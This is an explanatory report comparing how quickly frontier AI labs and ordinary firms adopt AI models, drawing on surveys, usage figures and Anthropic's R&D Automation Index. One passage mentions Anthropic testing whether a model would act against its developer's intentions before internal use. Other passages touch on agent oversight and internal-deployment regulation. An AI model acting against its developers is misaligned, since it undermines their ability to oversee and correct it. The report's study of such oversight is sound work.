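# Why frontier AI labs may adopt their own models faster than ordinary firms

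## What does it mean for an AI lab to adopt its own model?

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They sell access to these models and also use them in their own work, often before any customer can. They may also make a new model part of routine work sooner than other companies do. This matters because much of a lab's work is building the next model, so what its staff gain from the current model can go into its successor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which AI systems help to make more capable AI systems, which then help further. A shortage of computing power or trouble fitting AI into existing work could dampen the loop.

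### The terms

A model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data how to write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and companies count tokens to measure use and set prices. A coding agent is a system built around a model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with limited human direction. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, though people now use both for much other work too. An ordinary firm, such as a bank, pays a developer to use its models and doesn't train a frontier model of its own.

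Internal deployment means making a model available for work only inside the company that built it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) give a similar definition in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, would instead apply the term to any model that does sensitive work inside a lab, such as AI research or making training data, even if the public can use the same model. They would call models that outsiders cannot get "unreleased models". Their concern is oversight, for which it matters little whether customers also have the model. The narrower definition is more useful here because whether customers have the model matters a lot to a question about timing.

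Labs usually deploy a model internally before releasing it, but they may never release some models, which means ordinary firms can't adopt them at all. In August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than its top model, Mythos, and that it had no plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also allows for models that stay inside a company for their whole working life.

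The adoption lag is the time between a model being able to do a kind of work and an organisation routinely using it for that work. With the same model, a company may have a short lag for fixing software bugs and a long one for drafting contracts. A single use does not end the lag, because the use has to be routine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, separates adoption by the firm, by the business function and by the worker's task, because a firm can count as a user even if only its sales team uses AI.

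### Five stages

The lag divides roughly into five stages: getting access to the model, getting approval to use it, connecting it to code and data, learning what to delegate to it, and reorganising work around it. These stages overlap, and a new model can send an organisation back to an earlier one. There is decent evidence that the lag depends on more than the model itself. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares how OpenAI's own workers, its business customers and individual subscribers use Codex. The paper argues that if only capability mattered, use should look similar wherever the same model is available. It finds large differences, which it attributes to factors such as access to files, staff skills, managers' expectations and whether anyone is in place to review the output.

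Staff have access to a model once they can send it requests. In a lab, this can happen while colleagues are still finishing the model. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held with lab researchers and outside experts. According to the report, researchers often start using new models for their work before the public release. An ordinary firm has to wait for that release.

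Approval means that someone with the authority to decide has said staff may use the model, and for what. In an ordinary firm, the decision may involve a security team, lawyers and a purchasing department. Labs have this stage too. Charnock and colleagues record that before Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, to wide internal use, it set aside 24 hours to test whether the model would act against its developer's intentions.

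Then someone has to connect the model to the material it will work on. A coding agent that cannot see a company's code can give only general advice about it. Connecting the agent means granting it permissions, linking it to where the code and documents are stored, and deciding what it may change without asking. A lab has more freedom here than an outside supplier would. Kwon and Casper, in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), point out that a model sold to customers has limited access to sensitive data or infrastructure, while a company can give its own model full access to both. Toner and colleagues cite Anthropic's own account of one team, where new data scientists feed the entire codebase to Claude Code so that it can explain how the data flows.

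Learning what to delegate takes time, even for people who work at a lab. Staff have to find out which tasks the model does well, how to describe a task so that the model succeeds, and how closely to check the result. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that through August 2025 the average OpenAI worker still used Codex for less than 10% of their tokens and the chatbot ChatGPT for the rest. The average engineer had moved most of their use to Codex by December, and the legal, finance and recruiting departments followed around April 2026. Waiting for a public release cannot explain this delay, because these people worked for the company that made the tool.

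Some of that year was probably not lag, though. Codex improved a great deal over the same months, and lag for a given kind of work begins only once the model can do it. A lawyer at OpenAI who ignored the 2025 version may have judged it correctly. We can't tell from the usage figures how much of the delay came from people being slow to notice that Codex was useful and how much came from people waiting for it to improve.

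Reorganising is the stage at which the work itself changes. If an agent writes most of the code, engineers spend their days directing and checking it, and processes designed for people writing code slowly no longer make sense. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that as staff produced more code, human code review became a new bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads each proposed change before it is merged into the company's shared codebase. An organisation that doesn't reorganise can have every employee using a model and still gain little from it.

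### Two ways of being faster

"Labs adopt faster" can mean that they start earlier or that they take less time once they start. A lab's head start is the time its staff can use a model before the public can. The adoption lag begins on the day the model can do the work, so a head start shortens a lab's lag even if its staff are no quicker than anyone else at the remaining stages. Separating the two effects requires measuring how long each organisation takes from the day it gets access.

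In this invented example, a lab finishes a model that can rewrite old software in a newer programming language, a tedious job that both the lab and a large bank need done. The lab's staff can use the model at once, and the public gets it ten weeks later. The numbers are weeks spent at each stage.

| Stage (invented figures, in weeks) | Lab | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | 0 | 10 |
| Getting approval | 1 | 12 |
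| Connecting the model to code and data | 1 | 8 |
| Learning what to delegate | 6 | 8 |
| Reorganising the work | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 16 | 52 |

The bank reaches routine use 36 weeks after the lab. Ten of those weeks are the lab's head start between finishing the model and releasing it. The other 26 are because the bank moves more slowly through the later stages, mostly approval and connection. Its programmers learn almost as quickly as the lab's.

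A start-up with five programmers and no purchasing department would get the model on the day of public release and need only 12 weeks to reach routine use. It would finish in week 22, six weeks after the lab, although it took four weeks less than the lab once it had access. Anyone who looked only at the finishing dates would wrongly conclude that the lab was better at adopting AI.

The distinction also affects what anyone could do about the gap. Only the lab can shorten its head start, by releasing models sooner, but the rest of the gap is at least partly up to the firm. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* describes a widening gap among the company's business customers, in which the leading firms have the same models as the others but deepen their use faster. OpenAI has an interest in telling customers that they could use more of its product, but the comparison is useful because a head start can't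 explain the gap between these customers.

### Engineering and research

The lag depends on the kind of work, so it matters what people in a lab do. Toner and colleagues divide the work by the two main technical jobs. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch runs for crashes, fix bugs, make programs more efficient, build simulated environments and assemble datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get the lab's limited computing power.

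They also map this onto six activities from a small interview study of AI researchers. In this mapping, scientists create hypotheses and design experiments, engineers run experiments and analyse results, and both read other people's work and communicate. The line is blurry, because in practice many people do some of each. Chan and colleagues also count writing and debugging code as part of designing an experiment, which would put a good deal of engineering on the scientists' side.

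At the time of the July 2025 workshop, engineering tasks, especially coding, were among those where AI seemed to help most. Anthropic made a similar distinction in 2026, saying that its models could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but were much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. So a lab might have a very short adoption lag for engineering, while for parts of research the lag has not begun because the models are not yet good enough at the work.

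### Use, productivity and the pace of research

Use is how much people work with a model, measured in users, tokens or lines of code. A productivity gain is an increase in how much work each person does, compared with what they would do without AI. Research acceleration is an increase in the speed of AI research as a whole. People often confuse these, and it is easy to mistake heavy use for a large acceleration in research.

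Suppose a research team has enough computing power to run 20 experiments a week. Writing the code for them used to take most of the team's time. With a coding agent, it takes a day, and the team's token use rises tenfold. But the computers still run only 20 experiments a week, so results arrive no faster unless the team uses the time it saves to choose better experiments. This is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts limit its speed. If coding takes half of a project's time, even eliminating that work would only halve the total.

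Even "productivity gain" can mean more than one thing. In a survey, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked people to separate gains in speed (how much less time a task takes) from gains in value (how much more they produce of what their team or its leadership would want). Someone who uses an agent to quickly build a thing nobody needed has gained speed but not value. Anthropic's statements about a fourfold productivity uplift among its staff were similarly ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one literal reading, that the company would be as well off if every technical employee magically worked four hours for each hour they work now. That is a much stronger claim than saying some tasks take a quarter of the time.

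A large increase in code output can produce a much smaller increase in the pace of research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity and with colleagues who disagree, estimates the difference from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that a researcher used to spend half their time on code, that AI gives no help with the other half, and that a line of code is as valuable as before. In a standard economic model of production (Cobb-Douglas), the researcher's total output then rises to about 2.8 times its previous level (8 to the power of 0.5). Research also needs computing power, which coding agents do not supply. Kwa therefore uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and on computing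 to the power of 0.45. With computing held fixed, this gives an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times.

These adjustments reduce the eightfold figure to 2.8 and then to 1.8, even with a generous assumption about code quality. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Its August 2026 risk report estimated that AI was speeding up research progress by less than a factor of two, though the company was less confident in that judgement than before, SiliconANGLE reported.

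## How fast do ordinary firms take up AI, and where does the time go?

One official survey found that about a quarter of American businesses use AI, while another found that nearly four fifths were already using it a year earlier. Both surveys are careful, but they count different things, and neither measures how long a firm takes to get from first interest to routine use.

The lower figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's running table of the results, shows that 25.0% of businesses with employees used AI in the two weeks to November 1, 2026, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025. The Bureau recently began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead, with a note that this used to be called AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*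 (Willison, 2026) traces the change to an executive order. The new wording doesn't seem to have confused businesses much, since the share was 24.6% just before the change and 24.2% just after it.

The higher figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (2026), in which Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked almost 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. In the US, 78% of firms reported some use of AI, compared with 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia.

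### Why the surveys disagree

Part of the gap comes from weighting. The Census figure counts every firm equally, while the American figure of 78% gives more weight to firms with more employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), describes the 78% as the share of the workforce at firms that have adopted AI. Without the weights, it falls to 69.4%. Firms with 250 or more workers make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI more. By Willison's averages of the Census results to early October 2026, 40.7% of these large firms used AI, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four workers.

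Allen thinks differences in sampling and weighting are probably the biggest reason for the gap, but this may overstate their effect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* applies employment weights to the Census answers, which raises the share for November 2025 to January 2026 from 18% to 32%. This is still 46 points below what American executives reported at about the same time.

Much of the remainder probably comes from what people count as use. The executives picked from a list of technologies that included robotics, driverless vehicles and "data processing using machine learning", so a firm could qualify without using a chatbot. Counting only text generation with language models lowers the American figure from 78% to 54%. The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks, and until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used a chatbot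 to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. EIG, a US think tank, reports that use was 10% under that wording in September 2025 and 17.3% in November, once the question covered any business function. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still be thinking of more substantial use.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives know best what their firms are doing, and in late 2025 about a tenth of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. But Allen notes that executives may feel pressure to say they use it. UK surveys show a similar gap. The ONS, the national statistics office, found that about 35% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, while the executives' survey, which has the same minimum firm size in the UK, had found 71% about six months earlier.

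Payment records avoid some of these problems because nobody has to remember or interpret anything. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, based on data from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and payment software. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the share as 55.9% and makes clear that it describes the businesses in Ramp's transaction data. A firm that manages its spending through a young software company is probably keener on new software than most.

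For a comparison with labs, the Census figure is the better guide to how many ordinary firms have adopted AI. The executives' survey is closer to an upper limit on how many workers have an employer that uses AI at all.

### Wide use, small effects

The surveys agree much more closely about AI's effects. More than 90% of the executives said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not changed sales per employee, the survey's measure of productivity. In the US, the shares were 89% for employment and 91% for productivity. When the Census Bureau asked its respondents about employment that same winter, 95.7% reported no change, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

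One likely reason is that most of this use is shallow. The executives themselves used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28% did not use it at all. Among American firms that had adopted AI, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The British government's technology department (DSIT) commissioned a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses in early 2025. Its report, *AI Adoption Research*, finds that in firms using AI, an average of 30% of staff used it. A firm can therefore answer "yes" to any of these surveys with most of its adoption lag still to come.

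### From first interest to first use

DSIT's survey also measured delay, which is rare. Of the firms that had adopted AI, 71% said they had considered it for about one year before deploying it, 11% said two years, and 5% said three years or more. The measure is very coarse because interviewers asked for an answer to the nearest year. A firm that took 16 months would have said one year, and a firm that took three weeks may well have said the same. The figures also leave out firms that had not adopted AI. Four fifths of all the businesses surveyed neither used AI nor had plans to, and about half saw it as irrelevant to them.

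Firms that intend to use AI seem to start fairly soon. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, summarised by TechInformed, compares what businesses told the Census Bureau they expected with what they reported six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The totals could match even if many individual firms guessed wrong, but they suggest that more of the delay comes before firms decide to use AI, or after they start, than in between.

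The adoption process varies with the size of the firm. A small business can buy a chatbot subscription with a credit card in an afternoon. A large one usually has to buy AI through the same process it uses for other important software. A frontier lab can skip most of that process because it already owns the model.

The first delay is budgeting. Somebody has to make a case for the purchase, and where managers set budgets once a year, a tool that comes out in February may have to wait for the next round. The case also has to explain what the firm would use the tool for, and DSIT found that the lack of an identified need was one of the two most common reasons for not adopting AI, along with a lack of skills. Fewer firms named cost as a barrier, but 76% of those that did called it a significant one. Pricing by the token may make budgeting harder, since a department can't know in advance how many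 tokens it will use.

Next, the firm's security team examines the supplier. It typically sends a long questionnaire about where the supplier stores data, which of its employees can read them, and how quickly it would report a break-in. It may also ask for reports from outside auditors. A coding agent needs closer scrutiny than a chatbot because it can run commands and change files on the firm's own machines. This may be part of why 32% of businesses in DSIT's survey reported significant barriers to using AI agents, compared with 18% for text generation. Security checks may delay the average firm less than this suggests, though. Data security was among the most common worries in DSIT's interviews, but most businesses said their concerns had not stopped or delayed them. Most British businesses are small, and few of them have a security team that could delay adoption, as a bank's could.

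Lawyers then negotiate whether the supplier may train models on the firm's data, how long it may keep the data, which country it stores them in, and who pays if the output causes harm. If the data include personal information, European and British law requires a contract that sets out how the supplier may handle them. For riskier uses, the firm must also assess the risks in writing before it starts. Among businesses that named unclear regulation as a barrier, 72% called it significant.

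After signing a contract, a firm has to integrate the AI with its existing systems. Useful records may be in a 20-year-old database that only two people understand, or in several systems that list the same customer under different numbers. An off-the-shelf chatbot avoids this problem because it is separate from the firm's systems, but that also limits what it can do. In DSIT's survey, 65% of the firms that used or planned to use AI meant to invest in off-the-shelf applications over the next year, and 59% meant to build AI into their existing tools.

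Staff must also learn to use AI. Of firms planning to adopt it, 34% felt ready, while 54% of those already using it felt ready to expand. Some of that difference must arise because firms that feel ready adopt first, but some of it probably comes from learning by doing.

A firm does not have to repeat all of this for every new model. Once it has a contract, the supplier's next model often appears as a new option in the same menu, and most of the security and legal work carries over. So purchasing probably explains much of a large firm's delay in adopting its first coding agent, but much less of its delay in adopting later models. An existing contract does not shorten the last stage, redesigning the work.

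### The J-curve

Redesign can lower a firm's productivity before raising it. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, after the shape of a line that dips and then climbs above where it began. The firm has to buy new equipment, retrain staff and disrupt its work early on, and the benefits arrive later.

The most detailed evidence comes from McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They worked with the Census Bureau to ask American manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and again in 2021, and linked the answers to financial records for tens of thousands of businesses over nearly a decade. They used the answers to build an index of each plant's AI use, then compared it with the plant's total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs, including labour and machinery.

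Plants one standard deviation higher on the AI index were 1.33% less productive, after controlling for many other differences between them. This may understate the loss for a typical plant, because the plants that expect to gain the most from AI tend to adopt it first.

To get around this, the researchers needed something that changed whether a plant used AI but didn't otherwise affect its productivity. An earlier draft by McElheran and colleagues explains that they used plants' reports of whether a shortage of AI skills was a barrier to adoption. The idea is that two plants may have equally good prospects with AI, but only one has people who can run it. Comparing plants this way gives a productivity loss of roughly 44%.

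That number applies only to marginal adopters, meaning plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the right skills. McElheran and colleagues say they don't regard the loss as typical of digitally advanced factories that would have adopted AI anyway. The estimate is also valid only if reporting a skills shortage has no other link to productivity. That is debatable, because managers may notice that they lack AI skills only if they have seriously looked into using AI, and managers who do that may run better plants in general. This would make the loss look larger than it was. The estimate has also changed since the earlier draft, from April 2025, which put the loss at about 60 percentage points. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because a range of methods show losses on average.

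The study also found that plants using AI accumulated more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants fared worst. Many of them dropped management routines that had served them well, such as tracking production targets, which accounts for about half of their productivity loss. In an interview for MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, McElheran said that firms which had already digitised their operations had a much easier time.

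The upward part of the J shows in the growth figures. Between 2017 and 2021, younger plants with AI use one standard deviation higher had about 2% higher labour productivity growth. Among firms of all ages, greater AI use went with 0.8% growth in employment, while the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5%. These figures include only businesses that survived, so they leave out any that the dip helped put out of business. The exact year each plant adopted AI is unknown, so the length of the dip is also unknown.

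It is unclear how much of this applies to today's AI. The surveys came before ChatGPT, when AI in a factory meant tools such as cameras that spot defects or software that predicts when a machine will fail. Installing these disrupts work more than giving office workers a chatbot does. A chatbot that changes nobody's routine probably causes little dip or gain. Coding agents may be closer to the factory case, because a team has to change how it divides, reviews and tests its work to get the most from them.

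### AI as a "normal technology"

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build a general argument on delays of this kind. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products across society. Methods can improve in months, but adoption moves at the speed at which people, organisations and institutions change, and a better model does little to hurry a purchasing committee or a regulator. They expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because nobody there should depend on a tool until it has been shown to be reliable.

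The main historical example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and left everything else where it was, which gained them little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work to match. If AI is similar, its effects on the economy will also take decades, however good the models become.

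Executives who use AI for 1.5 hours a week and see no change in their firm's productivity fit this account well. It is harder to square with the growth in use among firms with 250 or more employees, where the share using AI rose from around 30% to around 40% between February and October 2026. Employees have also adopted AI ahead of their employers. Allen cites a household survey in which 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, when only about 18% of firms said they used any AI. Much of that difference comes from counting workers rather than firms, but early workplace surveys did find people using AI without their managers' approval, which skips the purchasing process. Only 12% of workers used it daily, though, so even this faster route had mostly led to light use.

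The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that most of the economy will be slow to adopt AI, but that this may not matter much for AI progress. A lab can use its models to build better ones without waiting for hospitals and banks to reorganise. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a fictional company puts its own agents to work on AI research, and its models improve very quickly while most other organisations have barely adapted. More capable agents might then shorten the delays elsewhere, for instance by connecting themselves to old databases.

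The reply is a good answer to any forecast of AI progress based on how slowly ordinary firms adopt AI, but only if labs escape the limits that hold other organisations back. Purchasing is just one of those limits. OpenAI's engineers had no supplier to vet and no contract to negotiate, and they still took months to switch to Codex.

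## How much do AI labs use their own models?

By the summer of 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code, and the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for about three times as many hours as its people were working. As recently as the start of 2025, Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's merged code, and in January 2026 the typical OpenAI researcher still used coding agents only a little. Nearly all the evidence comes from the two companies themselves. They chose what to measure and publish, and they mostly measured different things.

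### Anthropic's staff in August 2025

Anthropic (2025) published the first detailed account of a lab's use of its own models, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, in December. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from February and August. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. They also said it made them more productive.

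In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, people chose one of five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) for the share of their work that "involves Claude", so nobody reported the 59% figure directly. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of these bands, the true figure could be up to ten points higher or lower. The word "involves" also covers light use. An engineer who spends an afternoon on a bug and asks Claude one question about it could fairly say that the whole afternoon's work involved Claude. More than half of respondents said they could fully delegate 0–20% of their work.

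The 28% is less reliable, because people had to remember how they worked a year before. Anyone who had joined Anthropic since then may have been describing a previous job. The question about the past also covered "Claude/other AI tools", while the one about the present covered only Claude, so the difference in wording would, if anything, make the rise look smaller than it was.

I'd worry more about who answered.

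Posts in the company's chat channels brought in 68 of the responses. The other 64 came from direct messages to 207 people in 20 teams, a response rate of 31%. The interviews were with the first 53 people who responded. People who like Claude, or have strong opinions about it, were probably more likely to take part. The responses also weren't anonymous, and the respondents' employer makes the product. These problems probably inflate the 59%, but they are less likely to explain all of a doubling.

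Session transcripts are the study's most objective data because they don't depend on memory or enthusiasm. Between February and August 2025, Claude Code's longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 in the average session, while human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Building new features grew from 14% to 37% of use, and design and planning from 1% to 10%. But because of how Anthropic sampled the sessions, the transcripts show only changes in the mix of work, not in its total amount, so they can't confirm that use doubled.

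The survey answers about frequency may be the most useful for studying the adoption lag, because the lag ends only when use becomes routine. Six months after Claude Code's first public release, 55% of respondents used Claude every day for debugging, 42% for understanding existing code, and 37% for building new features. By this measure, a majority routinely used Claude for debugging but not for building features, although some may not have had features to build every day.

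The mix of uses also varied by team. The security team used Claude Code most often to understand code (49% of its use). The team that handles the first and largest stage of training Claude used it mostly to build new features (55%), which often meant running extra experiments. Non-technical staff used it mainly to fix problems with their networks or software tools.

### Who wrote the code?

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Claude Code came out as a research preview, the share was in the low single digits. This measure depends on a system that attributes each line to Claude or to something else, but it doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

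The 80% figure is the share of lines merged into production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The company also calls 80% conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and because the remaining lines include code that other software generated, not just human work.

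A rough calculation suggests these gaps matter. With merged code up eightfold, an engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day would now merge 800, of which up to 160 would not count as Claude's. Engineers who spend their days directing agents are unlikely to write more code by hand than they did before, so much of those 160 lines is probably automatic output or unattributed work by Claude. That would put the human share well below 20%.

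The 80% figure is a share of code, but it is easy to misread as a share of engineers. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) describes a post that made this mistake and then asked readers whether their own engineers were three months or three years behind. A few heavy users can produce a large share of a company's code, so the figure doesn't show how many engineers had changed the way they work.

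A high share of AI-written code does not imply an equally large amount of useful work. Redwood Research argued in October 2025 that engineers could get less than twice as much done even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. If an engineer writes the same 100 lines as before and Claude adds 900 lines of charts and small tools that nobody would otherwise have made, Claude's share is 90%, but the engineer has done no more of the original work than before.

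Anthropic published the figures with remarks from one employee, who said they had started relying heavily on Claude about a year earlier and had written no code by hand for about five months. Going from heavy use to no handwritten code therefore took this employee roughly seven months. Anthropic selected the quotation, so this employee may have been faster than most.

### The R&D Automation Index

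Writing code is only part of AI research, which also involves deciding what the code should do. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented an index that tries to cover the whole process, alongside measures of how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026) reported that the company plans to publish the measures regularly.

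The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that resembles the levels of automation for self-driving cars. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes the levels. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At the next levels, it assists people and then collaborates with them. At level 4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, and at level 5 it needs no people.

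To apply the scale, Anthropic first listed what its researchers and engineers do. It took about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, chat messages and other documents from July 2026, then sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the task's level on the scale.

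In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous. So people and Claude were still doing most of the work together.

The 26% is compatible with Claude writing over 80% of the code, because Claude can write all of the code for an experiment without leading the work. A researcher might choose the experiment, break it into steps and have Claude program each one.

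Claude is rating its own contribution, which is an obvious problem. Using one copy to investigate and another to judge stops a single copy from defending its own findings, but both copies could share a tendency to overrate or underrate what Claude did. The source material may also add bias, because agents leave written records of nearly everything they do, while a researcher who works out an idea on a walk leaves none.

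These biases affect the level more than the trend. If the judge was equally lenient in both months, it would have inflated the February figure too, so leniency alone can't easily explain the rise from less than 1% to 26%. The rise could still exaggerate the underlying change if many tasks in February were just below the line between collaborating and leading, and a modest improvement moved them above it. The comparison could also be affected if Anthropic applied its July task list to February, because that would have left out work that people did in February but had stopped doing by July.

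Anthropic also has an interest in reporting a high figure. It sells Claude to companies that want to automate their work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI, and the case for one looks stronger if AI is quickly taking over AI research. The figure may still be right, but these interests make outside checks more valuable. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

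The evidence from such checks can be hard to share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early attempt, drew on extensive access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep competitors from getting information that could speed up their work. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

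Anthropic also put the number of agents running at about 30,000, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic's analysis of agent oversight covered more than a billion decisions by agents in August 2026. Neither number measures adoption well, because an agent that occasionally checks a log counts the same as one that writes code all day.

### OpenAI's researchers in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) follows the company's research organisation from January to August. It uses "researcher" for anyone in that organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures cover most but not all use of coding agents, because the tools were changing quickly.

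OpenAI found that the median researcher in this group used coding agents only modestly in January. By mid-August, the median researcher used them every day, and that use would have cost several hundred dollars a day at API prices.

This and OpenAI's earlier finding that its average engineer had moved most of their use to Codex by December 2025 can both be true, because the earlier figure is a share of each person's tokens and the later one is an amount. Someone who sends a few requests a day, most of them to Codex, has moved most of their use there but doesn't yet use agents much. The two reports also cover different groups of staff. Together they suggest that OpenAI's staff switched to Codex first and gave it a large part of their work only months later.

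Before June 2026, the research organisation's agents together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 of them is 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. A researcher could reach that by running four agents at once for a little over six hours. The count includes subagents, which other agents start to handle part of a job.

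An agent-workday therefore measures time rather than output. An agent may finish some tasks much faster than a person would, and spend hours failing at others that a person could do quickly. Splitting a job among five subagents can also raise the count without increasing the amount of work done. Because 3.1 is a ratio of totals, heavy users raise it. A researcher at the 90th percentile used about twelve times as many tokens as the median researcher, measured at API prices.

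Anthropic reports a higher ratio on a similar measure. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the hours of "interactive" AI agents outnumbered employees' hours by six to one. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's staff use agents twice as much as OpenAI's, because OpenAI's ratio covers only its research organisation, and the two companies may differ in which agents they include and when they count one as running.

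OpenAI also looked at what the agents were doing. It sorted their tokens using another Epoch AI scheme, which divides AI research into six phases:

- deciding what to work on
- designing experiments and systems
- building code and datasets
- running training and tests
- analysing the results
- communicating them

In January, most of the tokens went to code for research and infrastructure. By August, use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring experiments and training jobs for problems. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total.

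Token counts are a poor guide to how important each kind of work is, though. Monitoring a training run overnight can use a huge number of tokens, while a decision to cancel it takes a sentence. Planning would probably account for a small share of tokens even if agents made many of the important decisions. Better evidence that people still make those decisions comes from elsewhere in the report, where OpenAI states that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

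The growth in technical help from models is also visible outside the token counts. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. This is some of the best evidence of routine use at either company, because people had stopped doing something they used to do. In Anthropic's interviews a year earlier, one employee had estimated that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude instead of colleagues, a hint of the same change.

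Routine use still involved a lot of supervision. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But researchers had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

### From a usable tool to majority use

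These figures give a rough estimate of how long each lab took to go from having a coding agent to using it for most of at least one kind of work. The periods in the table start in February 2025 for Anthropic, when it released a public preview of Claude Code, and in April 2025 for OpenAI, when it released Codex. Staff who had the tools earlier took that much longer than the table shows.

| Measure | When it passed half | Months from release |
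|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: work that involves Claude, by staff's own estimate | By August 2025 | 6 or fewer |
| OpenAI: average engineer's tokens that go to Codex | By December 2025 | About 8 |
| Anthropic: merged code that Claude wrote | Between February 2025 and May 2026 | 15 or fewer |
| OpenAI: agents' share of total hours in the research organisation | Between June and mid-August 2026 | 14 to 16 |
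| Anthropic: AI research and development that Claude leads | Not by August 2026 | More than 18 |

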